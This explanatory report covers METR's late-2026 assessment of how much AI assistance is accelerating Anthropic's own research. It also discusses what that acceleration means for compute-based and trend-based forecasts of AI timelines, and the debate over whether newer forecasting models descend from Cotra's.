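In late 2026, capability growth at Anthropic sped up while growth in its training compute did not, which tested that division. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures for different kinds of training, staffing data and surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

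The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company had made about two years' worth of ordinary progress since October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR was sure that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up its training compute faster. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

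The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis:

| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

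The two middle figures come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica still considers the central finding significant. At 1.1x there would be almost nothing to explain, so the 95% interval on the headline figure understates the result's uncertainty.

Some of the supporting evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers very little weight because employees put little effort into them and individual speedups don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the answers were accurate, a 12-fold gain in staff productivity while models improved only twice as fast would mean there was some other bottleneck, and compute for experiments is an obvious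 candidate. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's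 work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a road map for others". METR also had internal figures on the efficiency of algorithms, data and chips, the kind a forecaster would need to work out how much each input contributed.

### What the study does to each kind of forecast

The finding suggests that calendar trends may not keep the same slope. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which overlaps with the years behind the four-month doubling time. If horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, they would now double about every two months, and the wait for a one-year horizon at 80% reliability would shrink from 37 months to about 19. But a trend line can't show when the pace will change, so it gives no reason to expect the faster pace to last.

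The strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which compute is the only input, can't produce a faster trend unless compute grows faster. METR's statement covers only training compute, so faster growth in experiment compute could in principle explain the acceleration. But METR attributed most of it to AI assistance, which suggests a role for research labour, an input the strict version leaves out.

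If effective compute tracks the index, the whole increase has to come from software. Suppose effective compute had been growing by one OOM a year, half from physical compute and half from software. At 1.9 times that pace, it grows by 1.9 OOMs a year. Physical compute still supplies 0.5, so software has to supply 1.4, almost three times as much as before. Algorithmic progress then goes from about 3x a year to about 25x.

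Few forecasters expected this much acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Zvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Compute models that include AI research labour, such as the AI Futures Project's, can represent it, though the August inputs to that project's model had made it very unlikely.

Compute still matters under this finding. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is much less than 80% of progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. The remaining 1.18, about 60% of current progress, comes from everything else, including compute that is still growing. If a slowdown halved that remainder without affecting AI's contribution, the pace would fall to 1.31, still above the old trend. AI's contribution would probably fall too, because agents need chips to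 run on and to test their ideas.

With the values in Whitfill and colleagues' version of the model with researchers, if compute growth fell lastingly from 4x to 2x a year, research labour would have to grow 6.7x a year to keep horizons on trend, compared with 1.6x for OpenAI's staff in recent years. Labour would have to keep growing at that rate, because a one-time jump brings only a temporary burst of progress when ideas get harder to find. AI agents might manage this for a while, since companies can copy them and they keep improving, but human hiring could not.

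METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as more information arrived. Power, chips and money look most likely to become constraints after those 12 months.

### The dispute over descent from Cotra's model

The newer models still combine a supply of effective compute with a requirement, so forecasters disagree about whether they descend from Cotra's. Kokotajlo thinks his do. He recalls replacing each parameter in her spreadsheet with a value he considered more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He had once called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model. In that comparison, he ranked extrapolating past AI performance as a lower-tier method, like forecasting the climate from a graph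 of past temperatures.

His view explains why the AI Futures Project went back to a compute model in December 2025, after the mostly calendar-based method of April. The three forecasts share less than the argument about descent might suggest:

| | Cotra, 2020 | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advances over time | Affordable compute and algorithms | Time horizons, sped up by AI research | Compute, staff and AI labour |
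| Source of the requirement | The brain and evolution | A target time horizon | A target time horizon, converted into effective compute |
| AI speeds up its own development | No | Yes | Yes |

One critic finds it odd to credit Cotra for models that so obviously don't build on hers. Yudkowsky, who criticised biological anchors soon after her report, goes further and says he can't imagine how anyone could build something sound on that foundation. If the foundation is the brain-based requirement, the December model doesn't use it, and its developers could remove every anchor without changing any forecast date. If it is the structure, the December model does take that from hers, but the structure assumes only that developers will build the system once they can afford what it takes, which is compatible with almost any date.

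A more serious objection is that the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, so forecasters may be choosing parameters to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo thinks that working with the model changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he finds it hard to be sure. He accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and says intuition is still central to his own forecasts. He values the model because it helps him state, refine and sometimes change his intuitions.

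Later data partly support him. In the simplest version of the calculation, correcting only the growth rates, and not the biological assumptions, would have moved the date from 2050 to the early 2030s, close to his. But he also thought her compute requirement was too high, and forecasters have had no comparable measurement to test that judgement.
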